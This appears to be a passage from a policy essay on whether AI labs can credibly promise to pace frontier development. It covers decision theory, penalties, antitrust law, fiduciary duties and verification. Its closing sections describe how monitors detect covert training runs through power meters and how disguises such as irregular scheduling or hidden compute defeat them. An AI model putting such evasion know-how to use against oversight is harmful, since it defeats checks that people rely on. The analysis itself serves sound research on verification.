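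With exact copies, the evidential approach gives the same answer. The two come apart when choices are correlated for some other reason. Suppose labs tend to slow down whenever chips are scarce. On a simple evidential view, A's slowing down is good news because it suggests that B is slowing down too. A functional decision theorist ignores this correlation, since B is responding to the shortage and not to anything like A's reasoning. (More careful versions of evidential decision theory can avoid the mistake as well, because A's leader would know about the shortage.)

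Defenders of causal decision theory say that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards a choice, however the player arrives at it, and that anyone can make that choice. They concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of how a functional decision theorist should imagine her own procedure giving an answer it doesn't give, which is like imagining that a correct sum came out differently. It is obvious how far one decision depends on the other when the two people are perfect twins, but the theory doesn't yet provide a way to work this out for the heads of two companies who agree about some things and not others.

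### Keeping a promise after the benefit has arrived

So far neither lab has known the other's choice. If B slows down first and A sees it, A's choice is no longer evidence about B's choice. An evidential reasoner then compares 45 with 63 and races, just as a causal reasoner would.

Derek Parfit's hitchhiker is in the same position. He is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take him to the city if he will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't make him pay, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once he is in the city, paying gains him nothing, and both causal and evidential reasoners would keep the money. If they foresee this, they can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves them in the desert.

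A hitchhiker who follows functional decision theory pays the driver, because the driver's decision to give him a ride depended on a prediction that he would pay. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it would have been rational for him to bind himself in advance to paying, it is rational for him to act as though he had. The objection is that he is already in the city, and refusing to pay can't put him back in the desert.

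Suppose lab B slows down only if it predicts that lab A will follow, and that its predictions are correct with probability t. If B doesn't slow down, both race. A can expect 45t + 30(1 − t) if it is a lab that would follow, and 63(1 − t) + 30t if it isn't. A therefore does better as a lab that keeps its word when t is above about 0.69, and as one that breaks it when t is lower.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle raises a doubt about whether such a promise can be sincere. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars to intend, at midnight, to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If she has the intention at midnight, she will be paid in the morning, whether or not she later drinks. By the afternoon she will have no reason to drink, and since she knows this at midnight, it is hard to see how she could intend to. A lab leader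 who knows that she would race ahead once her rival slowed down has the same problem. She can announce that she will slow down too, but she can't intend to, even though she would benefit from having that intention.

### The constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that the person who had formed the intention should drink the toxin, because drinking is part of a plan that makes her life go better. His book *Morals by Agreement* extends this to promises in general. It distinguishes straightforward maximisers, who break an agreement whenever that pays, from constrained maximisers, who keep agreements with people they recognise as constrained maximisers and otherwise behave like straightforward ones. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines Gauthier's argument in two steps. First, becoming a constrained maximiser is rational because constrained maximisers do best in dealings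 with each other. Second, once someone has acquired this disposition, acting on it is rational.

On the labs' figures, two constrained maximisers who recognise each other get 45 each, while a lab whose rival recognises it as a straightforward maximiser gets 30. This resembles the case of the programs that read each other's code, except that each side has to judge a person's character.

Parfit pointed out that it would be better still to seem trustworthy while planning to cheat. Gauthier replied that people are too translucent to manage this, meaning others can often see what they really intend. But Parfit's main objection in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) is that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it.

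Parfit's example has two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One keeps trying to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb, and the other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to kill them both over a coconut. Becoming this way made sense, but it would be absurd to die for a coconut as a result. Gauthier revised his view to deal with such cases, so that someone who knows that acquiring a disposition has made his life worse need not act on it. Parfit argued that this doesn't go far enough, since a disposition that once saved a person's life can still be disastrous now, and the disposition has to be useful when the person acts on it. Trustworthiness is useful while people are negotiating, but it may no longer be useful when they have to keep their promises.

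Parfit allowed an exception for people who must keep an old agreement while negotiating a new one. Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, similarly recommends taking one box if Newcomb's problem will recur indefinitely and both boxes if it arises only once. On either account, labs would keep their promises for the sake of future dealings, as in the fourth view.

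The objection matters less for labs than for moral philosophy, because B only needs to know whether A will keep its promise, not whether keeping it is rational. Parfit agreed that a self-interested person should become trustworthy if she can. But he added that she would then gain by losing her trustworthy disposition just long enough to break a promise secretly.

### Sharing the future with the loser

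A proposal on the forum LessWrong, *How LDT helps reduce the AI arms race*, applies this kind of reasoning to AI companies. LDT stands for logical decision theory, a family of theories that includes functional decision theory. In the proposal's example, Alice and Bob each run a company and hope to build a superintelligence that will shape the future according to their own values. The proposal is that both slow down and that the winner has its AI serve a mixture of both leaders' values. The loser's values get weight only to the extent that the loser would have done the same. A superintelligence could supposedly work out what the loser would have done, so a leader who secretly raced would get nothing if she lost.

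A commenter answered with a toy model. The whole future is worth 1 to whoever controls it, and the winner decides how much to give the loser. If both companies race, their AI destroys everything and both get 0. If neither races, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, it has an 80% chance of winning.

The commenter first objects that fair sharing is only one of many possible equilibria. If Alice is certain to race, Bob does better by slowing down and keeping a 20% chance of winning than by racing and getting nothing. Alice may therefore try to convince him that she won't back down. If Bob tries the same, both race and get nothing.

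The other objection is that slowing down and sharing are separate acts. A leader can slow down now, but she can't easily commit herself to share after she has won. By then, neither she nor any successor will have an incentive to share, so the loser can't count on being rewarded for slowing down.

In the model, a problem also seems to remain even if both leaders are certain to share as promised. When both follow the procedure, each ends up with half the future. If Alice races while Bob follows it, she has an 80% chance of getting everything. She would prefer the procedure only if half the future were worth more than 80% of the whole to her. She might value it that highly, since half of everything may be almost as good as all of it. The result also assumes that one company can race alone without any danger. If racing alone led to catastrophe more than 37.5% of the time, even a leader who valued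 half the future exactly half as much as the whole would prefer to follow the procedure.

The exchange therefore shows that a winner who was known to share could give the loser a reason to have slowed down, but not that the winner would share. She is in the same position as the hitchhiker after he reaches the city, except that she may also be the most powerful person in the world. Even if a superintelligence can tell what the loser would have done, that doesn't help the loser know beforehand what the winner will do.

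### Whether real leaders are similar enough

Hofstadter's friends fell well short of the similarity that the labs need. Two of them picked at random would have made the same choice about 56% of the time, usually by both defecting. One married couple chose differently. The friends were playing for small sums, and lab leaders may know far more about one another's thinking, but those differences would have to matter a lot to raise the figure to 79%.

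Even if B were certain to race whenever A raced, A would need at least a 61% chance that B would slow down whenever A did. The labs' past behaviour can't show that they meet this threshold. Two labs that have always raced have made the same choice every time, but we can't infer from this what one would do if the other slowed down. OpenAI matched Anthropic's offer to admit embedded evaluators after seeing it, which is evidence that one lab will respond to another. This fits the fourth view better than the fifth.

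Leaders who reason alike also can't trust each other to pace unless their reasoning favours pacing. Lewis would defect against his own replica, so two labs run by people who thought like him would each get 30. To trust each other, the leaders would have to share a theory of choice that most of Hofstadter's friends rejected, and each would have to know that the other accepted it.

Small doubts can then grow, as Hofstadter showed with a game he named after his friend Bob Wolf. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back is the better bet only if each of the others is at least 89% likely to hold back too. A player with a slight doubt realises that the others probably share it, and that they have realised the same about her. Her doubt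 grows until pressing seems the only safe choice. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt" and thought cleverer players would succumb to it sooner.

Gauthier's argument requires leaders to be able to read one another, not to think alike. As *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out, modelling someone else's way of deciding is much like judging them by reputation. Rivals can learn something about each other from years of interviews, hiring and public disputes. But a leader who intends to cheat has good reason to build the same reputation as one who doesn't, and a good record on small promises may be a poor guide to how someone will act when the prize is enormous. Embedded evaluators can report what a lab is doing, which is easier to observe than what its chief executive would do if a rival stopped.

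Another problem is that the company makes the promise, but the disposition belongs to its leader, who may be replaced or overruled. Suppose two current leaders would make matching decisions 90% of the time, but if a board or a successor made one of the decisions instead, the labs would match only half the time. If the chance of that happening is above about 28%, the overall probability of a match falls below 0.79 and the evidential case for pacing fails. Writing the leaders' intentions into company rules would help only if the next board couldn't easily change those rules.

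## The view that only the law can make promises binding

People who hold this view think labs will keep a promise to slow down only if a court or a regulator can make them. They reason that a new board can replace a chief executive and rewrite a company's rules, but it can't repeal a statute. The government could enforce a pact that the labs had drawn up themselves, or order every lab to slow down, including those that had promised nothing.

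### How large the penalty must be

Suppose each lab promises to slow down if the other does, and deposits a bond with a third party, which keeps the money if it catches the lab breaking its promise. In the original table, a lab gains 18 points by breaking its promise. If the third party has a probability d of detecting this, the lab does at least as well by keeping its promise when the bond is worth at least 18/d points. The minimum bond is therefore 20 points if d is 0.9 and 60 points if d is 0.3.

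A lab may be unable to raise a bond of 60, because it can expect to earn only 45 points by keeping its promise. If it can put up at most 45, the bond works only when d is 0.4 or higher. A larger prize also requires a larger bond. In the sceptics' case, where the prize is ten times as large, the bond would have to be 200 even when d is 0.9.

The government might instead fine the lab afterwards, but it can't collect anything if the lab's racing has caused a catastrophe. In the example, a lone racer has a 70% chance of avoiding one. The fine therefore has to be at least 18/(0.7d), which is about 29 points when d is 0.9 and 86 when d is 0.3.

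No penalty for breaking a conditional promise can rule out both labs racing, because if B races, A can race too without breaking its word. Each lab therefore still needs some assurance about the other. A law, however, can forbid a lab from racing regardless of what the other does. A lab gains 23 points by racing against a rival that races, so a penalty of at least 23/d (about 26 or 77 points) makes pacing the better choice whether or not its rival races. The labs would then have to trust the regulator instead of each other.

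### Punishing every unsafe developer, or only those that pledged

A regulator that punishes all risky work may also stop work that was worth the risk. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) ask whether it would be better to punish risky work only when the developer had promised to be safe.

In the model, two developers race for a prize of 10,000 points over about 100 rounds. A developer loses 1 point per round only when it works safely. Unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, but it may end in a disaster that wipes out everything the developer has gained. The two also split 4 points of income each round in proportion to their speed.

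Before they start, they can pledge to work safely, and the pledge takes effect only if both make it. There are five strategies:

- Pledge and keep the pledge, but never punish a partner who breaks it.
- Pledge, keep the pledge and punish a partner who breaks it.
- Pledge, then work unsafely anyway.
- Refuse to pledge and work unsafely.
- Refuse to pledge but work safely.

Developers that keep their pledges work unsafely when the other side refuses to pledge. Punishment slows the offender, in the main examples from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a safe developer. The partner that imposes the punishment also loses speed, with the loss set at 0.3 in the low case and 1 in the high case. In another version, an outside institution such as the European Union imposes the punishment, and the partner loses no speed.

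Han and colleagues follow a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. The results depend on the risk of disaster from unsafe work:

| Risk of disaster | What pays the two developers best | Punishing all unsafe work | Punishing only broken pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Both unsafe | Too much safe work if punishing is cheap and effective | Mostly unsafe work, by developers that refused to pledge |
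| 33% to 78% | Both safe | Often unsafe work if punishing is expensive | Less unsafe work with most penalties |
| Above 78% | Both safe | Mostly safe work | Mostly safe work |

So blanket punishment does as well as the pledge when the risk is high, but has no clear advantage at any level of risk. The pledge helps in the middle range because refusing it brings no advantage, since a developer that refuses ends up in a race instead of facing a slow rival it can exploit. But some developers still pledge and cheat if punishment harms the punisher too much relative to its effect.

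The case against blanket punishment rests largely on the low-risk range, where the model is a poor guide to frontier AI because a disaster in the model ruins only the developer that took the risk. Han and colleagues can therefore count unsafe work as the best outcome at a 30% risk of disaster, which few people would accept if the disaster also killed bystanders. The result for the middle range is more relevant, since the developers themselves would be better off there if they all worked safely. Han and colleagues suggest that legal contracts could enforce the pledges, but contracts between competitors raise legal problems that the model leaves out.

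### The case for a statute

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July petition signed by AI company employees, says that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The petition doesn't ask for a law or say how fast AI should advance, which may be why people from rival companies could sign it.

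In November, Amodei called for a law that would cover only frontier companies. Each company would have to assess the risks whenever it began to train a new model or use one internally, and a government agency or a licensed outside body would test the model. Each would also have to let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

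He also proposed what he called a speed limit. A company that built a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. Diario TI reported that safety work would be exempt. The rule is meant to stop AI systems from speeding up their own development faster than people can follow. It might also make promises easier to keep, because a lab that had secretly built a better model couldn't legally use it to improve the next one straight away.

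Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said the company may lengthen it. Even so, the difference between 14 days and 60 is what one would expect under the sixth view, since a lab can accept a longer delay when its competitors must do the same.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much time the longer wait would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. If the rule took effect in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, he expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These figures are the medians of wide ranges. Lifland thinks the wait should be longer.

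Amodei's remaining principle would slow frontier development more directly. A company could not train or deploy a model above certain capability levels unless its safety and security had improved to match. Lifland would prefer to limit the computing power companies spend on AI research. He also doubts a domestic slowdown can make the risk very small, because he thinks reducing it that much would take many years and the United States isn't that far ahead of China.

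Amodei's November proposal settles some of the questions that Anthropic's June statement left open. Under his proposed law, a model's capabilities would trigger the restriction, better safeguards would lift it, and an agency would judge both. But he leaves the thresholds to the agency, so nobody can yet tell how much the law would slow developers down. He wants a well-defined process to keep the agency's decisions from being arbitrary. Lifland expects contested judgement calls anyway because risk assessment is still so crude, but he would give the government the power to block models regardless.

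Some people would rely on liability instead, letting companies choose their own pace and making them pay for any harm. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei rejects this as insufficient on its own, but he wants to keep existing liability alongside regulation, so complying with the new law wouldn't protect a company from being sued. Like a fine after the fact, liability by itself can't make a company pay more than it is worth, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be nobody left to sue.

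Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the OpenAI proposal *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day, 30 November. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could loosen over time. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards to pass each capability threshold. NDTV Profit reported that the criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor what a model is doing.

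OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that labs calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. UA.News also notes that OpenAI doesn't explain what role the government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without a penalty, a shared standard doesn't change the labs' payoffs. A legislature could adopt the same limits and add penalties, but Altman and Brockman's proposal doesn't depend on legislation.

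### Objections to waiting for the government

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of regulatory capture, or getting the state to write rules that protect a company from its competitors. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that he later called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and described their wish for an exemption from competition law as a pretext for building a cartel. The charge gained some support in October, when a draft bill leaked that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. One of Anthropic's lobbyists then promised revisions, including to the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states are free to exceed.

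The economist Alex Tabarrok replied that real regulatory capture is slow and mostly happens behind closed doors, whereas the debate about AI is public and much of the public distrusts the industry. A law that covers only frontier companies would also exempt most small ones, at least until they got close to the frontier. Even a rule that benefits Anthropic could make Anthropic's promise credible, as long as Anthropic can't escape the penalty. Sacks's objection is more about who would profit from a slowdown than about whether the law could enforce one.

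A harder problem for this view is that the government may refuse to act. Donald Trump dismissed the companies' safety concerns as a "hoax" and criticised calls for guardrails, as Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reported. The White House later issued an accord that encouraged embedded evaluators, but it is voluntary, so it can't penalise a lab that breaks its promise. If this view is right and the government won't legislate, the labs' promises won't bind them for now.

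Others want the labs to start anyway. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July petition but added that he would like labs to begin designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Altman reportedly told OpenAI's employees that the industry would have to set up a standards body without relying on the US government to lead. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that labs already have a strong incentive to fix unsafe models because customers won't buy a dangerous product. That may be true of faults customers notice, but customers have less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

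### Why a pact could be illegal

Labs that act together without the government may break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against collusion, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, which means no justification is considered.

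Agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example of a per se antitrust violation. Felstead points out that a joint pause would look much like one, since rival labs would be promising each other to hold back new models. If a court took that view, the labs couldn't defend themselves by showing that the pause had made the world safer.

The rule of reason might not protect them either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Labs that say competition is pushing them to build AI too fast make a similar argument.

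The engineers banned competitive bidding on simple and difficult projects alike, whereas labs could limit a pause to models that had failed a safety test. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards such a pause, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mainly on people outside the industry. But a company's lawyers would have to advise it before any court had ruled, and warn it of years of litigation, class actions and damages of three times the proven loss.

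On the figures in the original table, these costs could make an agreement pointless. Each lab gains 15 points if both pace instead of racing. Suppose a lab's customers could prove a loss of 10 points, so that the lab would have to pay 30 if it lost in court. With an even chance of losing, it would pay 15 points on average, as much as it gained from the pact.

Felstead's main worry is that the terms needed to make a pause work would also prove that the labs had an agreement. The labs would need to commit themselves, notify each other, verify compliance and penalise defectors, and a prosecutor could use all of this as evidence. The economics of cartels supports this worry, since the standard explanation is that price-fixers keep their promises because they watch each other and retaliate against cheats. A lab that slows down on its own has made no agreement, so it runs little legal risk, but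 its rivals may overtake it.

The legal risk also depends on who enforces the agreement. Of the arrangements in *Coordinated Pausing*, Felstead considers a formal pact between labs the legally riskiest. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still stop the others' work. The legal problem also makes the pact a weaker commitment, because American courts generally won't enforce a promise to restrain trade illegally. A lab that broke such a pact could argue that it owed the others nothing.

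Some lawyers are more optimistic. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophic risk increase output and promote competition. He would defend them as ancillary restraints, restrictions that support a legitimate joint project and so are not illegal per se. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, told Clubic that the labs had made their position worse by talking about slowing down. He thinks they should have emphasised joint safety protocols and treated slower releases as a side effect.

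Companies that work together on safety can break the law if they agree to limit how much of it they provide. Carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion for agreeing not to go beyond what the law required. Labs would be at less legal risk if they agreed on a minimum standard of safety rather than a maximum. However, a limit on the pace of development is a maximum on something that customers want.

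The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research some antitrust protection by requiring courts to judge qualifying joint ventures by the rule of reason. Holland & Knight warns, however, that existing protections of this kind only partly cover pacing agreements. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a statute requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because companies that slow down to obey the law are plainly not conspiring, but he considers this the least likely solution in the near term.

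### Whether the labs need a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would require government support. He asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, replied that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind didn't need a waiver to work together on safety and had already been doing so for several weeks.

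Amodei and Lehane may both be right, because "work on safety" covers different activities. Miller (2026), a lawyer at the firm V&E, describes the waiver in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* as permission for competing labs to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. If the companies only share test results or methods for monitoring models, they are much less likely to restrict anyone's output. Miller thinks existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. But a conditional promise to slow down would limit the pace of development, where the legal risk is greatest.

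On 18 September, four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in a federal court in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). According to ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), the alleged victims include paying subscribers. The plaintiffs want triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement.

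Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs have no leaked emails or secret witnesses and rely almost entirely on the executives' public statements. Their complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance. The plaintiffs also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

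The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. Companies often respond to each other in public without agreeing to anything, and a court may decide that the executives had only expressed similar opinions. But "we will slow down if you do" is unusually risky wording for a company, because it sounds like an offer that a rival can accept by saying yes. A lab can reduce the risk by making its promise vaguer, though its rivals would learn less from it. Leaving out the condition would also help, but the lab would then be slowing down alone if nobody followed.

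American officials have given the labs little encouragement since the waiver request. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that in April, before the request, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said he was open to "creative solutions" and determined to crack down on unlawful collaboration. The department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had also opened an inquiry into new guidance on how competitors may cooperate. But Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that in September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions.

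By 7 October, the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Koenig described the exemption the companies sought as broad, though Amodei had called for a narrow one. Lawmakers and smaller technology companies also worried that it would strengthen the largest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

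Favourable guidance from the agencies would indicate what federal officials were unlikely to prosecute, but consumers and state attorneys general could still sue. An exemption passed by Congress could stop those lawsuits, but it wouldn't make a lab keep its promise, because the temptation to race would be as strong as before. The labs would also need a contract with a large enough penalty, or a law that made the slower pace compulsory.

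### Whether directors can keep a costly promise

A company's directors owe it and its shareholders fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of care and loyalty. Holland & Knight lists these duties among the risks labs should consider before joining a pacing agreement. A shareholder could complain that the board had given up an enormous potential gain to keep a promise to a competitor.

This complaint would usually fail in Delaware, the state whose law governs many large American companies. Courts there rarely overrule a business decision that directors made in good faith, on good information and without a conflict of interest. A board could argue that racing might destroy the company, make it forfeit its bond or provoke its rivals to race as well. But if the lab has posted no bond and its rival can't retaliate, breaking the promise earns it 18 points more on the original figures. The board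 would then have to rely on dangers not included in the table, such as losing customers' trust.

Anthropic's directors have more freedom than most because the company is a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, the board of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of others the company affects. The directors could therefore accept a loss to make AI safer without claiming that shareholders would eventually profit. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is an ordinary corporation, so its board would need to justify a slowdown as serving the company's long-term value.

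But a board that is free to keep a promise is usually also free to break it. Anthropic's directors could decide that the public would benefit more if a careful company stayed in the lead. Only shareholders who own a minimum stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so rivals and members of the public can't. Public benefit status makes a costly promise easier to keep, but it doesn't make the promise binding.

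Shareholders can also pressure a board without going to court, by selling their shares or voting for other directors. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November. Its shares fell below the offer price of $83 the following week, but rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay to its next model. Investors showed no sign of alarm that morning, but this is little evidence of how they would react to a long slowdown that let a competitor overtake the company.

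Under Delaware law, directors can't knowingly make a company break the law, even if the profit would exceed the fine. If Congress required labs to slow down, a board therefore couldn't choose to continue at full speed and pay the penalty. But the same rule would require directors to stop keeping a private agreement to slow down if they knew it violated the Sherman Act.

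## Whether a breach would be seen in time

Fines, forfeited bonds and retaliation deter a lab only if it thinks somebody will notice when it breaks its promise. The chance of somebody noticing depends on what the promise covers, because outsiders can see some kinds of AI work far more easily than others.

### How likely detection has to be

In the original table, suppose labs A and B have both promised to pace, and A secretly races. Let d be the chance that B finds out early enough to race too. If B does, each lab gets 30. If it doesn't, A gets 63. A gets 45 by keeping its promise, so cheating doesn't pay when

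45 ≥ 30d + 63(1 − d),

which means that d is at least 18/33, or about 0.55.

B therefore doesn't have to be close to certain of catching A, but it has to catch A early. If A has already built a lead that raises its payoff in the open race from 30 to 40, d has to be at least 0.78.

Whether a lab cheats depends partly on how likely it thinks it is to be caught. A lab that overrates its ability to keep secrets may cheat even when the real chance of detection is 90%. Monitors could correct this by showing labs what they can detect, but that would also help labs work out which breaches the monitors would miss.

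In the riskier table, A would get only 36 by racing alone, so it would keep its promise even if B couldn't see what A was doing. But B can't tell which table A has in mind, so B would still want to check.

### What false alarms do

A monitor may also accuse a lab that has kept its promise. Let f be the chance of this, and suppose any accusation ends the pact, so both labs race and get 30. Keeping the promise is then worth 45 − 15f, and cheating is no better when d is at least (18 + 15f)/33.

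| Chance of a false alarm | Value of keeping the promise | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45.0 | 55% |
| 10% | 43.5 | 59% |
| 25% | 41.3 | 66% |
| 50% | 37.5 | 77% |

False alarms make cheating more attractive because an honest lab may lose the pact anyway. A monitor that accuses labs on weaker evidence will catch more cheats (raising d) but also accuse more honest labs (raising f). On these figures, the weaker standard still improves deterrence as long as d rises by at least about half as much as f.

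More seriously, false alarms may end the pact. If a monitor checks every month and has a 10% chance of a false alarm each time, an honest lab has only a 28% chance of getting through a year without an accusation. Most of the accusations may also be wrong. If labs cheat in 5% of months and the monitor catches 90% of the cheating, then in 1,000 months it would correctly accuse a lab 45 times and wrongly accuse one 95 times.

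B should therefore investigate before it starts to race. If it waits for a second, equally accurate and independent check to confirm the first, the chance of detection falls to 81%, but the chance of a false alarm falls to 1%. An honest lab then has an 89% chance of getting through the year without a false alarm. But a second check takes time, and two checks that rely on the same records aren't really independent. A lab that wants to leave the pact might also use a false alarm as an excuse.

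### What there is to observe

A lab can speed up in several ways, and they leave different kinds of evidence.

| Activity | Possible evidence | How a breach could escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Power use, chip counts, computer logs | The lab uses an undeclared site or disguises the run |
| Experiments on smaller models | Job logs, code | They fit into spare capacity and look like ordinary work |
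| Use of new models in research | Records of which jobs used which model | The lab keeps the records and can label the work as safety research |
| Staff assigned to capability work | Interviews, staffing plans, whistleblowers | Job titles reveal little, and people do more than one kind of work |
| Algorithmic insights | Internal papers, code, test scores of unreleased models | An idea leaves no physical trace, and scores can rise for other reasons |

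Large training runs are the easiest to detect, but they may not explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own development work, though it considered that figure very uncertain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that METR was confident the cause wasn't faster growth in training compute. An inspector who checked only the growth rate of Anthropic's training compute would therefore have missed the change.

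Watching released models isn't enough either. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress hadn't changed.

Even with its access, METR couldn't measure the speed-up precisely and thought it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If a pact had limited Anthropic to 1.5 times its earlier rate, METR couldn't have said with confidence whether the company had broken it. In informal polls, employees told METR that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

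A pact would be easier to check if it limited specific acts, such as starting a training run above a certain size or using a new model for research before a waiting period ends. But a lab could then put more effort into whatever the rules left out.

### Reading the electricity meter

During a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that finds this rhythm in readings from a meter outside the operator's control and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down.

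They tested the program on simulated data centres that claimed to be mostly running finished models for users. When the operator didn't try to hide a training run, the program detected it from five minutes of readings at least 96% of the time, with a 1% false-alarm rate. They then tried eight ways to disguise a run, and only an extreme form of irregular scheduling worked well. At its most effective, it hid 73% of five-minute samples. Over a full day the program still caught 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, but nearly all the others would have escaped this test however long it continued. In trials on a small language model, training with this disguise took 93% more computing to reach the same result.

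An 87% chance of detection is well above the 55% that labs A and B need, but it applies only to sites with a meter. If a lab might use a site nobody knows about, the overall chance of detection stays above 55% only if the secret run is at least 63% likely to happen at a metered site. False alarms also add up across sites. With a hundred honest sites and a 0.1% false-alarm rate at each, there is about a 10% chance of at least one.

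That 0.1% may be optimistic for real data centres, because all the power data came from a simulation. The program also detects training only indirectly, by looking for a rhythm in power use. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that large batches of routine tests and some ways of serving users could produce a similar rhythm. The program isn't meant to catch small experiments, since even the honest sites in the simulation used about a tenth of their computing power to train or adjust smaller models.

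A lab that has agreed to slow down will still be training openly at some of its sites, where a monitor needs to know how much computing it is doing. That is much harder to tell from an electricity meter. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, points out that the energy a chip needs for one operation depends on the data, the number format and the chip's speed, all of which the operator controls. The same amount of electricity could therefore power a few energy-intensive operations or many that use less energy.

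On Nvidia's A100 chips, a power reading couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity, even if the inspector could confirm what the declared work was. (The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format.) This is a worst case, but in an actual test the researchers hid work equal to 41%. More checks would help:

- If inspectors rerun the declared work on their own chips, the most that a lab could hide falls to 34%.
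- If they can also assume that the hidden work resembles a real language model and that the chip stays in use throughout, it falls to about 6%.

But rerunning the work helps only if inspectors know how fast the monitored chips were running, and no method of checking that is ready to deploy. Without such a check, the limit remains at about 100%. Kimpson and colleagues also measured individual chips of one model and offer no equivalent calculation for a whole data centre. If the 6% figure did apply to a large site, it could still be enough for many small experiments.

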